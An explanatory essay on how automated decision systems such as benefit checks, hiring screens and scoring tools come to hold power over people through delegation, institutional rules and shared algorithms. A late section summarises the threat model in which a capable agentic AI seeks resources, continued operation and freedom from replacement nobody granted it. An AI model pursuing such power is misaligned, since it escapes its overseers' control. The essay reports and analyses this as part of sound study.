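# How automated decision systems acquire power over people without superhuman capability

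## What does it mean for an automated system to have power over people?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or supplies the main input to one. Governments use such systems to assess benefit claims and visa applications, banks to judge creditworthiness, employers to shortlist applicants, and some American courts to inform bail decisions. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, points out that Roger Clarke wrote about surveillance through data in 1988, Helen Nissenbaum about blurred accountability in 1996, and Danielle Citron about computerised power without due process in 2008, and that the problems they described remain relevant. Much of the vocabulary for the subject comes from Lazar's account of power.

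The deployer is the organisation that adopts a system and uses it on people. The operator is the official or employee who works with the system's outputs, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. Often there is also a vendor, the company that designed the software and sold it to the deployer.

### Four kinds of software, one claim

Suppose Ruth, a cleaner with a damaged shoulder, claims a disability benefit. She sends the agency her payslips, a doctor's letter and a form, but the form arrives nine days late because she was in hospital.

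The agency may use a program that applies fixed rules. Someone wrote the conditions in advance (savings below a limit, a medical certificate, a claim within thirty days of stopping work), and the program checks them in order. It rejects Ruth's claim because she filed after the thirty-day deadline. The program will reject the same form every time, and anyone who can read the code can explain why.

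The agency may instead use a statistical score. Analysts pick a few factors, such as earnings and recent changes of address, and use records of past claims to calculate how heavily each should count. The score might give Ruth's claim a 31 per cent chance of containing an error.

With a learned model, people give up more of that choice. A machine-learning program learns which patterns matter and how they combine from past claims, sometimes across a vast number of variables. Nobody wrote the rule that produces Ruth's number, and quite possibly nobody can state it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, notes that such models often pick up correlations that people find unintuitive, with sudden jumps where people would expect a smooth change.

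A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text. Given Ruth's file, it can summarise the doctor's letter and draft a recommendation with a reason. It may mention the hospital stay in a sentence or leave it out, and a second run may produce a different result.

Any of these systems can advise, filter or decide. A system advises when an officer reads Ruth's file with the score or summary alongside and then makes up her own mind. It filters when it sorts claims before an officer sees them, sending Ruth's either to quick payment or to the fraud team. It makes the decision itself when the refusal letter goes out and no official opens the file unless Ruth complains. Which role a system has depends little on how sophisticated it is. A crude rule program can issue final refusals while a language model only summarises. A filter can also make the final decision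 in practice, as when a recruitment filter drops an applicant before anyone reads her CV and nobody considers her again.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to generative AI, and it counts a decision as partly automated even if the software only gives an officer a summary. It excludes programs that only apply a criterion set out in law, such as a minimum age of 18, because they don't replace human judgment. That exclusion is sensible for rules about replacing judgment, but it is too broad for a study of power, because a program that misreads a date of birth can shut someone out of a benefit as completely as a neural network can.

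### Power over

Philosophers distinguish power to do something, which is roughly ability, from power over someone, which is a relation between two parties. For example, robotics may give a factory owner more power to make cars. Ruth's case concerns the second kind, power over someone. On Lazar's definition, A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, options, or beliefs and desires, and B cannot do the same to A.

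The agency can affect Ruth in all of these ways, and she can do nothing comparable to it. It affects her interests directly when it stops her money. It affects her options if its online form has no way to submit a late claim. Nobody forbids her to explain about the hospital, but the form has no box for it. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this technological management, meaning that the designer makes unwanted behaviour impossible instead of punishing it. The agency affects her beliefs if it wrongly tells her in a letter that she has no case, so that she never appeals.

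The definition doesn't require a bad outcome. If the agency approves Ruth's claim, it has still exercised power over her, because it could have denied the claim. The condition that power runs only one way is more open to dispute. Lazar concedes that some theorists would allow A and B to have power over each other, but he thinks little in his argument would change if they were right. The dispute hardly matters for benefit claims, because the agency has far more power over the claimant than the claimant has over the agency.

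Lazar measures power along three dimensions. Degree is how substantial and robust A's effects on B are, counting risks as well as actual harms and benefits. Scope is how much of B's life and how many of B's choices the power affects. Concentration is how many people A has power over. An agency that pays Ruth's only income has a high degree of power over her. If the agency also controls her housing application and her child's school place, its power is wide in scope too.

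Automation can raise all of them. A lender whose software automatically disables a car after a missed payment will enforce the penalty nearly every time, while one that must go through debt collectors may never bother. The software gives the lender a higher degree of power over the borrower even though the contract is no harsher. Lazar's example of concentration is COMPAS, a program that Northpointe sold to American courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Before such tools, he argues, no individual could influence bail decisions across several jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do it by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

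Concentration also makes small effects matter. Suppose an agency that handles two million claims a year moves a cut-off slightly, so that one claim in a hundred changes from approval to refusal. Each claimant's risk of refusal rises only modestly, but twenty thousand people a year lose the benefit.

### Authority, in fact and by right

Power is distinct from authority, which can be de facto or legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, substantially revised in 2025) describes a state as a de facto authority when it maintains order and people generally obey it because many of them, or at least its officials, think it has the right to rule. A legitimate authority actually has that right. An earlier version of the entry contrasts both with bare power, which can work through threats and offers alone. It also describes an opposing view, held by Thomas Hobbes and the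 jurist John Austin, that de facto authority needs only sanctions, order and obedience, whatever the subjects think of their ruler.

These ideas were developed for states and need slight changes to apply to software. An automated decision system has de facto authority when people treat its outputs as settling a matter, whether or not they should. This definition is closer to Hobbes and Austin than to the majority view, because a caseworker may follow a score every day while privately thinking it is worthless. The system has legitimate authority only if someone is morally entitled to settle matters that way, which for Lazar depends on the ends, the procedure and the people in charge.

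The encyclopedia also distinguishes between theoretical and practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, gives people a reason to believe something, while a practical authority gives them a reason to act. Ruth's score of 31 per cent seems like a diagnosis, because it is an estimate that an officer may or may not find convincing. But if a manager tells staff to open an investigation whenever the score passes 30, the score becomes an instruction that applies whatever the officer believes about Ruth, even though the software has not changed.

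Inside organisations, the right to decide can also be separate from effective control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the first formal authority and the second real authority. Shareholders, for instance, formally control a company's board but often have limited control over it in practice.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose one project, or none, from several that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one project would turn out very badly. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and finding out costs each of them effort. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If she does not know and the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, since picking blind could be worse. His favourite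 is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is therefore

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigating. The middle term is where the subordinate has real authority. It covers a share (1 − E)·e of all decisions, and throughout it the boss keeps her full right to overrule him.

Now put a benefits officer in the boss's place and a scoring system in the subordinate's. If the officer has time to look properly into one file in ten, E is 0.1. If the system produces a recommendation for every file, e is in effect 1, and the system's outputs settle nine files in ten, although the officer signs every letter. (The numbers are invented; the arithmetic is Aghion and Tirole's.)

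The analogy has limits. Much of the 1997 paper is about how real authority encourages a subordinate to gather information, and software needs no encouragement. More seriously, the subordinate in the model admits when he has learned nothing, but a scoring program will typically return a number for any complete file, including files it handles badly. So an officer who rubber-stamps a system's output may be acting as the boss in the model does, but without the boss's reason, which is that the proposal comes from an informed subordinate.

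*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies the same family of theory to public administration and emphasizes expertise, since an agent who knows far more than the principal becomes hard to monitor or override. A gap in expertise can cause a loss of control, but it isn't required. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss loses control whenever she is uninformed about the case in front of her, and too much work is enough to leave her uninformed.

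### Does the software itself hold the power?

So far, the agency has held the power and used the system to exercise it. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar likewise explains that saying an algorithm exercises power over people is generally shorthand for saying that it lets those who design or deploy it exercise that power. He allows exceptions and offers a test for finding them. A very probably holds power over B when A can make a substantial difference to B, could have done otherwise, and is not effectively controlled by anyone else.

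Ruth's fixed-rule program meets the condition about substantial effects, since it stops her money, but it fails the rest. A late date produces a refusal on every run, and the agency can change thirty days to sixty whenever it likes. If the people who wrote the program have retired and nobody left is willing to change the code, the agency's control is not very effective. Even then, the program cannot do otherwise, so it seems better to say that the agency has lost effective control of a power it still uses than that the program has acquired one.

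The case is harder when the system is a language model. Suppose the agency instructs it to accept late claims where the claimant had a good reason, but nobody specifies whether a nine-day delay after a hospital stay qualifies. The model's output settles that question for Ruth, and a differently worded hospital letter might have changed the result.

Lazar's own argument starts from how companies train chatbots. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a model a set of written principles. One copy of the model wrote pairs of answers to many prompts, another copy ranked each pair against the principles, and Anthropic used the rankings for further training. The original principles overlapped, conflicted and had no order of priority, so the model did most of the interpreting without human input. When the resulting chatbot refuses a request, it removes an option from the user, and on Lazar's view the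 model exercises power there alongside the company. He words the test differently here, saying that a system exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people in ways its designers and deployers cannot foresee and control in advance. He adds that the system also remains a tool for the company's power, and that none of this makes it conscious or morally responsible.

He is less settled on this than the argument suggests, and a footnote in the same lecture is hard to reconcile fully with it. There he writes that relations between a person and a bot thus far reduce to relations between people, namely the user and whoever designed or deployed the bot. Generative AI may change that one day, he writes, "but we are not there yet."

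In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) rejects the idea that an automated system can have power over people. He argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility, whereas AI systems get their purposes from outside. If ChatGPT answers the same question in two ways, it does so because its developers deliberately built in a random element. When a system does not serve its purpose, the people who run it adjust it, as they would a tool. He thinks talk of independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use these systems for their own ends.

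Some of Rehak's objections don't apply to Lazar, who never claimed that a system needs consciousness or responsibility to have power. The objection about randomness is better, because it is doubtful that picking a different word by chance amounts to being able to do otherwise in any interesting sense. Their main disagreement, though, is over how much control counts as effective. The agency can rewrite the model's instructions or switch it off, but it can also retrain or dismiss a human caseworker, and that doesn't mean caseworkers have no power over claimants. If this kind of general control were enough to cancel power, very few employees would have any. However, the language model has room to interpret "good reason" only because the agency left the phrase vague, when it could have written a list. Lazar's view looks stronger where no such list is feasible and nobody checks the cases, while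 Rehak's is the simpler description in other situations.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes well beyond Lazar. It proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. This is a claim about how the systems function and does not imply that they are persons. The paper's examples are systems that screen job applicants and determine loan approvals with minimal human involvement. These show that organisations hand over decisions in bulk, but they give little support to the claim that the systems are separate actors. A bank that never looks at an individual loan can still choose the cut-off for approval and change it the next day.

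For fixed rules, simple scores and most models that sort claims or applicants, then, the power belongs to people, though it may be unclear which ones. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's observation that a formal right to command does not guarantee obedience. It argues that when AI agents are used, the control that a title doesn't guarantee goes to whoever designs and configures them. The argument rests on analogy, not data, but it fits Ruth's claim well enough. The person with the most influence over her claim might be a contractor who typed "30" into a settings file, or an engineer at the vendor who chose what the score would predict. The agency's director may not know who either of them is.

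## Why does that power not require superhuman ability?

The program that refused Ruth's claim could do little more than compare two dates. The agency exercised power over her through it because staff had arranged for payments to stop when a date was late. Even a more capable program could not have stopped her money unless someone had connected it to the payments.

In 2015 the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the argument in general terms in *The Singularity*, a short essay for the website Edge. The singularity is the supposed moment when artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and takes over. Dennett thought the idea had the marks of an urban legend, and that worrying about it distracted people from the closer danger that they were handing control of their affairs to machines that cannot think.

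Dennett feared that machines "basically clueless in almost all regards" would end up with authority far beyond their competence. He thought people drift into this because every step is sensible. Nobody does long sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong, and a driver with satellite navigation has little reason to read a map. But people tend to credit a useful machine with more understanding than it has, so they give it work that nobody designed it for and trust the results when they shouldn't. They also stop practising, and after a while they can't easily take the work back.

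The program at Ruth's agency could have gained this power over fifteen years. The agency buys it to calculate payments, because clerks make arithmetic mistakes, and then has it check dates, which is also easy. The checks seem to work, so managers let the program send refusals for late claims and stop training new officers to judge excuses. By the time Ruth's form arrives, the officers who used to ask late claimants for their reasons have retired, and the program in effect decides whether a hospital stay counts as an excuse, though nobody chose to give it that job.

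Dennett's essay is a sketch, and his examples don't quite support his fear that people will give machines authority beyond their competence. Calculators and satellite navigation are better than people at the tasks people give them. The danger lies in the later steps, when people extend a machine's job because it did the earlier one well, but for these he offers only a psychological tendency and no cases. An organisation may also adopt a mediocre program because it is cheap, without overrating it. His point about the loss of skill seems the most important for power. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a boss who loses skill is less likely to know the case for herself, so she really controls a smaller share of decisions.

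### Two earlier warnings

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made a similar argument in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In a review of Wiener's previous book, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle had imagined a machine that would govern whole populations by predicting their behaviour. Wiener feared that some people would use such a machine to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machine itself was far too crude to act independently and seize control.

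Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may be able to criticise what a machine does but be too slow for the criticism to matter, like a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. The machine doesn't need general intelligence for this, only enough speed to finish before anyone can check what it is doing.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements back into questions. Although ELIZA understood nothing, his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum tells the story in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he also describes large programs that many people have patched over the years. No one understands these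 programs as a whole any longer, but the organisations that run them cannot do without them.

Wiener and Weizenbaum thus describe different ways of reaching the same outcome. Ruth's agency might keep an outdated program because it suits the director, because refusals go out faster than anyone can read them, or because nobody dares change the code. In each case, she loses her benefit. Weizenbaum also held that computers ought not to make some decisions even if they become able to, a claim that matters more now than it did in 1976.

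### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the "slippery" idea of intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is roughly what a system can do, while they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They regard power as the property that matters when judging what AI will do to society.

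The power to modify an environment is broader than Lazar's power over people, since a bulldozer has it too, but the distinction between capability and power applies to both. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, and that many of the limits on its power are, and should be, outside the system itself. However much a laboratory improves a model, the model gets the right to approve loans only if someone at a bank grants it.

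Narayanan and Kapoor intend this mainly as reassurance. They conclude that great capability does not automatically bring power, so people can stay in control of very advanced AI. Dennett concludes that a machine can come to hold great authority with very little capability. Both conclusions follow from the premise that people outside a system determine what it may do, since those people can withhold authority from a brilliant system or give it to a crude one.

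The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the same idea to people in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He writes that Donald Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not because he is the best problem-solver on Earth.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes this. It grants that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but points out that they hire the cleverest, as governments hire physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. This is a fair point about rulers, and perhaps about agencies, which need competent staff to run, but it does not show that the software itself has to be intelligent. Ruth's agency employs lawyers, managers and programmers, and the date check works because of what they set up around it.

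### One screen, ten employers

An official who refuses claims by hand can refuse only so many in a day and has to face each one. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly treats the loss of that limit as a risk in its own right. It notes that employers once turned down qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, and that even if they turned down all of them, a person had to carry the burden of each decision. Software removes that burden and lets many organisations use the same judgment at once.

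Suppose Omar applies to ten employers, and each of them passes half its applicants on to an interview. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject him is one half multiplied by itself ten times:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Suppose ten employers use the same screen to assess a job applicant, and it gives them all the same answer. If the screen has a 1 in 2 chance of rejecting him, he has a 1 in 2 chance of being rejected by all ten.

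If ten employers each interview half of the same applicants, the average applicant gets five interviews whether the employers judge independently or share one screening system. With independent judgments, most applicants get between three and seven interviews, while the shared system gives half of them ten and the other half none. No employer could notice this from its own records, because each still interviews half of those who apply.

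The calculation does not include the screen's accuracy. If the screen tossed a coin once for each applicant and sent the result to all ten employers, about half the applicants would still be shut out. The screen's effect on Omar depends on how many employers follow it.

Partial sharing is enough to do most of this. Say that a share r of applicants get the same answer everywhere, perhaps because the screens all react to one unusual feature of a CV, and that employers judge the rest independently. An applicant's chance of ten rejections is then

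r/2 + (1 − r)/1,024

With r at only 10 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 20, roughly fifty times the independent figure.

Real employers' decisions were never independent. Some applicants lack a licence that every job requires, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that human hiring managers share biases, tending to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with a non-native accent. So 1 in 1,024 is too low an estimate for the time before software, and Omar's prospects changed less than the example suggests.

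Hedden and Raghavan also recount the case of Kyle Behm from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book. Employer after employer rejected him, and he eventually learned that they were all using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose recruitment software many employers use, after a similar series of rejections.

### Is exclusion by everyone worse?

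Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral problem by itself, but becomes one when the same arbitrary judgment shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. An applicant rejected by one employer because of the typeface on his CV can apply elsewhere, unless other employers reject him for the same reason. They extend the argument to different algorithms built from the same data, so employers can't avoid the problem just by buying from different vendors.

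According to Hedden and Raghavan, Kathleen Creel argues in later work that people whom such a system shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject it, provided an alternative that imposed little burden would reduce the exclusion rather than just move it to someone else. She prefers an alternative in which each firm adds some randomness to its screening. She counts an applicant as having had a chance only if a human would consider the application.

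Hedden and Raghavan think this is wrong about when someone has a chance. A sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began, and an applicant rejected at the screen had a chance of getting the job while she was preparing her CV. They also doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if she never learns that she passed.

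Their main reply is that the number of jobs determines how many people go without one. If ten employers have one vacancy each and a thousand people apply, 990 go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The next employer may hire the person the first ranked second, since the top candidate has already been hired. They check this with three candidates, two jobs and random rankings. A given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of the 6 possible orders if the employers share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders if they rank separately, so the chance is one third either way.

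The result differs in the ten-employer example because it counts interviews and does not limit how many an employer can offer. Hedden and Raghavan's reply is therefore right about jobs with a fixed number of vacancies. It is less convincing for benefits, where an agency may have to pay everyone who meets the conditions, or for credit, where a lender can often approve anyone above a cut-off. In these cases, a shared error can increase the total number of people who get nothing.

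Even if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm may change who goes without one. Critics worry that it could lock out an entire race or sex, since one biased algorithm is more likely than many that are all biased in the same way. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate algorithms can also leave a whole group jobless, even if none of them ranks the group last, and that which arrangement is riskier depends on assumptions about the algorithms. They see one advantage in sharing an algorithm, because an investigator can find discrimination more easily when one ranking determines who is hired than when the outcome depends on dozens of rankings and the order in which firms hire.

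The argument so far concerns harm, and the reply changes little about power. Even if 990 people go without a job either way, it matters whether ten employers chose the ten who were hired or one vendor effectively did. The vendor has what Lazar calls concentrated power, because changing one setting alters the prospects of everyone who applied. This fits Hedden and Raghavan's point about discrimination, that a single setting is easier to correct because so much depends on it.

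### How a better algorithm can lead to worse choices

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a system can spread this widely without improving decisions overall.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgment, which is independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm but gives both the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever its rival does, even though the two firms would hire better people if both used their own judgment.

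The first condition concerns the value of a second opinion. Imagine a committee that needs to hire two people. It ranks the candidates and hires the one at the top. It can then take the candidate in second place, or meet again the next day, rank everyone afresh and take the best one left. If the new ranking has the same person on top, nothing is gained on average. If it has someone else on top, the committee gets a first choice where it would otherwise have settled for a second. Write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the first and second candidates in one ranking, and σ₁ for the value of the first candidate in an independent ranking of equal accuracy. The condition is

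E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

The first condition is that when two rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still worth more on average than the runner-up on that list. Two firms that share an algorithm give up the benefit of a second ranking. The second condition is that a firm does better when its rival is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates available.

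A small case shows the effect. Let three candidates be worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. Each wrong pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.5 for a firm's own judgment and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The firm then puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent. These numbers are made up for illustration, and they give the following average value for the person a firm hires:

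| | Rival uses its own judgment | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgment | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

In either column, the firm gains by switching to the algorithm. Both firms therefore switch, and both end up with 61.8 when they could have had 62.1. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey.

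The algorithm in the model has to be somewhat better than a recruiter, but the model leaves out recruiters' wages. If the algorithm were exactly as accurate as a firm's own judgment, and the firm's rival already used it, the firm would lose about 1.4 points per hire by adopting it too. It would still adopt the algorithm if the savings were worth more than that. A cheap system can therefore spread even if it is no better than people at the task.

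The loss in the table is under half a per cent, and later work suggests that such losses have a limit. Hedden and Raghavan report that, in a broader model where firms choose among shared and independent methods, the best possible total welfare is at most twice what firms reach when each pursues its own interest, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound for a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. These models measure welfare by the quality of the people firms hire, so they do not count harm to rejected applicants.

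Hedden and Raghavan also ran simulations with 1,000 candidates. Firms that shared one noisy estimate of each candidate hired worse people than firms with separate estimates. Firms did best when they shared the average of all the separate estimates. The harm to the firms therefore comes from lost information, and a shared system that pools enough information can avoid it. Hedden and Raghavan admit that no one may have enough incentive to build such a system.

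They think the most compelling objection is that a shared system may stop learning. If the first few people of a certain kind do badly by chance, a system that always picks the best-looking option will stop picking people of that kind and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. In their simulation, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each taking the one with the better record so far. The group failed to identify the better option more often when everyone saw the same record than when people were split into separate groups, each with its own record. The same could happen to Omar, because an employer that never interviews people like him will never find out that the screen was wrong.

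These are models and simulations, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 actual language models and included a CV-screening task. On one public set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Creel and Hellman's worry about different algorithms with the same data therefore seems justified for language models. The study did not follow real applicants through real hiring, so it doesn't show how many people get the same machine judgment everywhere they apply.

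### When the machines are no longer clueless

Dennett's description of machines as clueless in almost all regards was reasonable in 2015, but it doesn't fit the strongest systems of 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites new mathematical proofs, including an OpenAI model's refutation of a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures far more accurately than people had managed. An argument against automated authority that relies on machines being stupid therefore gets weaker every year.

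Part of the argument doesn't depend on superhuman ability. The calculation for Omar is the same whether a coin flip or a genius makes the decision. An agency doesn't replace its date check whenever a laboratory releases a better model. Competence also varies from one decision to another. A model that can prove theorems still can't take account of Ruth's hospital stay if the form has no place for it and nobody sends the letter.

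A more competent system would wrongly refuse fewer people. A good language model with Ruth's whole file, for example, might notice the hospital letter and recommend accepting the claim that the old program refused. But the agency would have as much power over her as before, and its officers would have less reason to question the output.

Dennett wrote that if IBM's Watson turned out to diagnose better than human experts, doctors would be morally obliged to use its results, and a doctor who defied it would be inviting a malpractice suit. The pressure to defer grows with the system's accuracy. Suppose a doctor makes 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 90 per cent right, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, they disagree in 260 cases and she is right in 180 of those, so she should usually trust herself. If the system is right 99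 per cent of the time, they disagree in 108 cases and she is right in only 9. Unless she can tell which 9, she will do better on average by always deferring to the system.

The better system makes only ten mistakes, but the doctor would have avoided nine of them, and nobody now catches those. After some years of deferring to the system, she may no longer be right 90 per cent of the time either. Narayanan and Kapoor generally expect people to remain in control, but they accept that in chess, a human player on a team with a computer can already hardly do better than defer to it. They think chess is unusual because it rewards speed, while their critic expects many other fields to follow.

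Competence may also increase concentration, because more employers will choose a model that is clearly the best. The findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that employers who choose a rival of similar quality may still get many of the same mistakes. The total number of mistakes will fall, but the people affected will have fewer other employers to turn to.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, try to state a limit that would hold however good the systems become. They argue that a human must remain answerable for some government decisions. Better output does not refute this claim, because it concerns accountability rather than quality. It is close to Weizenbaum's view that some decisions should not be left to computers, however capable they are. Engin and colleagues also accept that a government fails the public when it declines to use a system that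 would materially improve people's lives. Both demands are hard to satisfy when the answerable human makes more mistakes than the system. Accountability seems worth a few extra errors for a late benefit claim, which an officer can reopen, but many patients would presumably want the better answer for a cancer diagnosis.

### Power that only a very capable system could gain

Dennett's argument shows that systems can have authority without exceptional ability. It leaves open whether exceptional ability could bring power by other means, so it doesn't establish his claim that fear of superintelligence is a distraction from the nearer problem.

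*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four features that tend to make a system more of an agent: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a human in between, it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that build on one another over a long period. Ruth's date check has only the second to any significant degree. It can refuse her claim with no official involved, but it can't look for new ways to refuse claims or work to stop the agency from replacing it.

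A system with all four features and enough ability might seek power for itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, summarise the familiar argument that such a system could find resources, continued operation or freedom of action useful for almost any goal, and might therefore seek them even though nobody granted them. They stress that this is conditional and that not every capable AI must seek power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* takes the argument more seriously and predicts that future systems will hire people and other AIs to carry out their plans. This power would differ from the date check's because the system would have gained it for itself and people might be unable to take it away.

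Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent takes no responsibility away from the people who build and use it. They add that anyone who rules out agency in automated systems from the start will fail to notice when people are giving up their own. Dennett had the same worry about much simpler machines.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat gradual delegation and a system's own pursuit of power as separate routes to a loss of human control. They observe that quite limited systems can be hard to control when organisations use them widely or connect them to important decisions. Delegation can also make it easier for a system to pursue power. Such a system would need access to money, records and people's compliance. An agency has already provided much of that access if it lets software issue its payments and has dismissed the officers who could issue them by hand.

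## How does a system's output become a binding decision?

When a program gives Ruth's claim a 31 per cent chance of containing an error, the figure costs her money only if someone has arranged for it to have consequences. Agencies, legislatures and courts all make such arrangements, and several can apply to one claim.

### Outputs that count as decisions

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle argued that a piece of paper can be money because people collectively accept a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C", not because of anything about the paper itself. Under such a rule, notes from the authorized printer count as money in the United States. Searle called the result an institutional fact. A banknote's value depends on what people accept, unlike a mountain's height. Institutional facts also give people rights and duties, such as the right to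 settle a ten-dollar debt with a ten-dollar note.

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count in law as the head's own. A program's refusal of a claim therefore binds the claimant as much as an official's would.

Without such a rule, a similar output may bind nobody. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an officer of the Australian tax office entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer clear his debt, including interest, with one lump sum. He paid it, and the office later asked him for the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the office. In their view, the letter was not a decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The third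 judge dissented, partly because he thought the law had to adapt to automated decisions. Australian agencies could therefore hold people to a computer's output in one field and refuse to be bound by it in another.

An office can create the same kind of rule without a statute, as Ruth's agency does when a manager tells staff to investigate every case that scores above 30. Searle's account doesn't require anyone to approve of the rule, since people can go along with an institution they dislike.

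Trust in the machine isn't necessary either, Weggemans (2025) argues in *Computer Says No*, a study of why people obey digital technology. One of his examples is a cyclist who followed his navigation app into an Amsterdam motorway tunnel, although he had seen the red signs and remembered thinking he wasn't allowed in. The cyclist could have turned round without penalty. A caseworker who ignores a score may have to explain herself to a manager, so she has more reason to comply with an output she doubts.

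### Software that carries out the decision

If an official has to act on an output before it takes effect, she can delay or refuse. An agency removes that possibility when it connects the software directly to the payment system.

Unemployed people in Australia must attend appointments and look for work in return for benefits. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system automatically suspends a person's payment when it records certain failures to meet these requirements, and repeated failures can lead to cancellation. In 2022 Parliament changed the law to let officials decide whether to cancel a payment, which had previously been mandatory, but the agencies did not change their process to allow for this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2025 that they had cancelled the payments of 964 people under the old approach between April 2022 and July 2024.

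Parliament had changed the statute, but the old law in effect still applied to those people for two more years, without anyone having to disobey Parliament. An official can use a new power the day after reading about it, whereas a program applies the old rule until someone rewrites it.

Automatic execution also means a decision can take effect before the person has a chance to contest it. If Ruth gets a letter warning that her benefit will stop in a month, she can argue about the hospital stay while she still has money. If the payment just doesn't arrive, she has to argue while she is behind on her rent, and even if she wins, the decision will already have had much of its effect.

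### Which reasons an officer can record

Software can also shape a decision that a human makes. For example, an examiner decides an American disability claim, but has to do so using a computer program.

Examiners ask five questions in a fixed order: whether the applicant earns more than a set amount, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches a condition on an official list, whether the applicant could do their old job, and whether they could do any other. For the last question, examiners use the Social Security Administration's medical-vocational rules, which combine the physical work a person can still manage with their age, education and experience. If the applicant fits a rule exactly, the rule "directs" the answer. Otherwise, the examiner may use it only as a guide.

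*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), software that examiners must use when they first decide a disability claim. It takes them through the five questions on a series of screens with required fields, and it controls the order in which they consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. It then assembles their answers into a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official explanation and a key part of what judges read if the applicant appeals.

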